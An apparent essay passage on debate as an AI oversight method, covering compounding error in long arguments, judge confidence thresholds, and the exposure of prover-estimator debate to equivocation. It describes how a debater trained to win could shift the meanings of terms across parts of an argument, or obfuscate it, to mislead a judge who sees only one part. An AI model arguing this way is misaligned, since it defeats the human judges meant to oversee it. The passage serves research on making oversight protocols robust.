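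Precision also mattered in long arguments. In the physics debates, an honest argument could have 30 or more steps before anyone had expanded half of it. If each step is 96 per cent likely to be right and errors are independent, a 30-step argument has a 29 per cent chance of being right. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is 74 per cent. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about individual steps to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Slight vagueness in each step can therefore decide the outcome of a long argument, even if it would be harmless in a short one.

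Vagueness is even more harmful under optimisation. Two colleagues who use "safe" loosely will usually understand each other, but a debater trained to win has a reason to look for every word whose meaning it can shift. Cross-examination was invented to counter this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Buhl and colleagues worry that a debater could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice. Prover-estimator debate is therefore more exposed to equivocation than an older protocol with a less exact theorem, because its own theorem takes the meaning of each claim as given.

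A colleague asked to prove that accounts are never overdrawn would be suspicious of a one-line proof and ask what we meant. Until AI systems do this reliably, somebody has to make the statement precise before handing it to them and reread it after they finish.

When Irving and colleagues first proposed debate, they claimed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but nobody had defined "harder" precisely. The claim was still clear enough to suggest an experiment, and the people who ran it found obfuscated arguments by watching debates about icebergs and trains. Formal definitions became useful later, when researchers wanted a protocol that would work against every dishonest debater, including those using strategies no volunteer had thought of.
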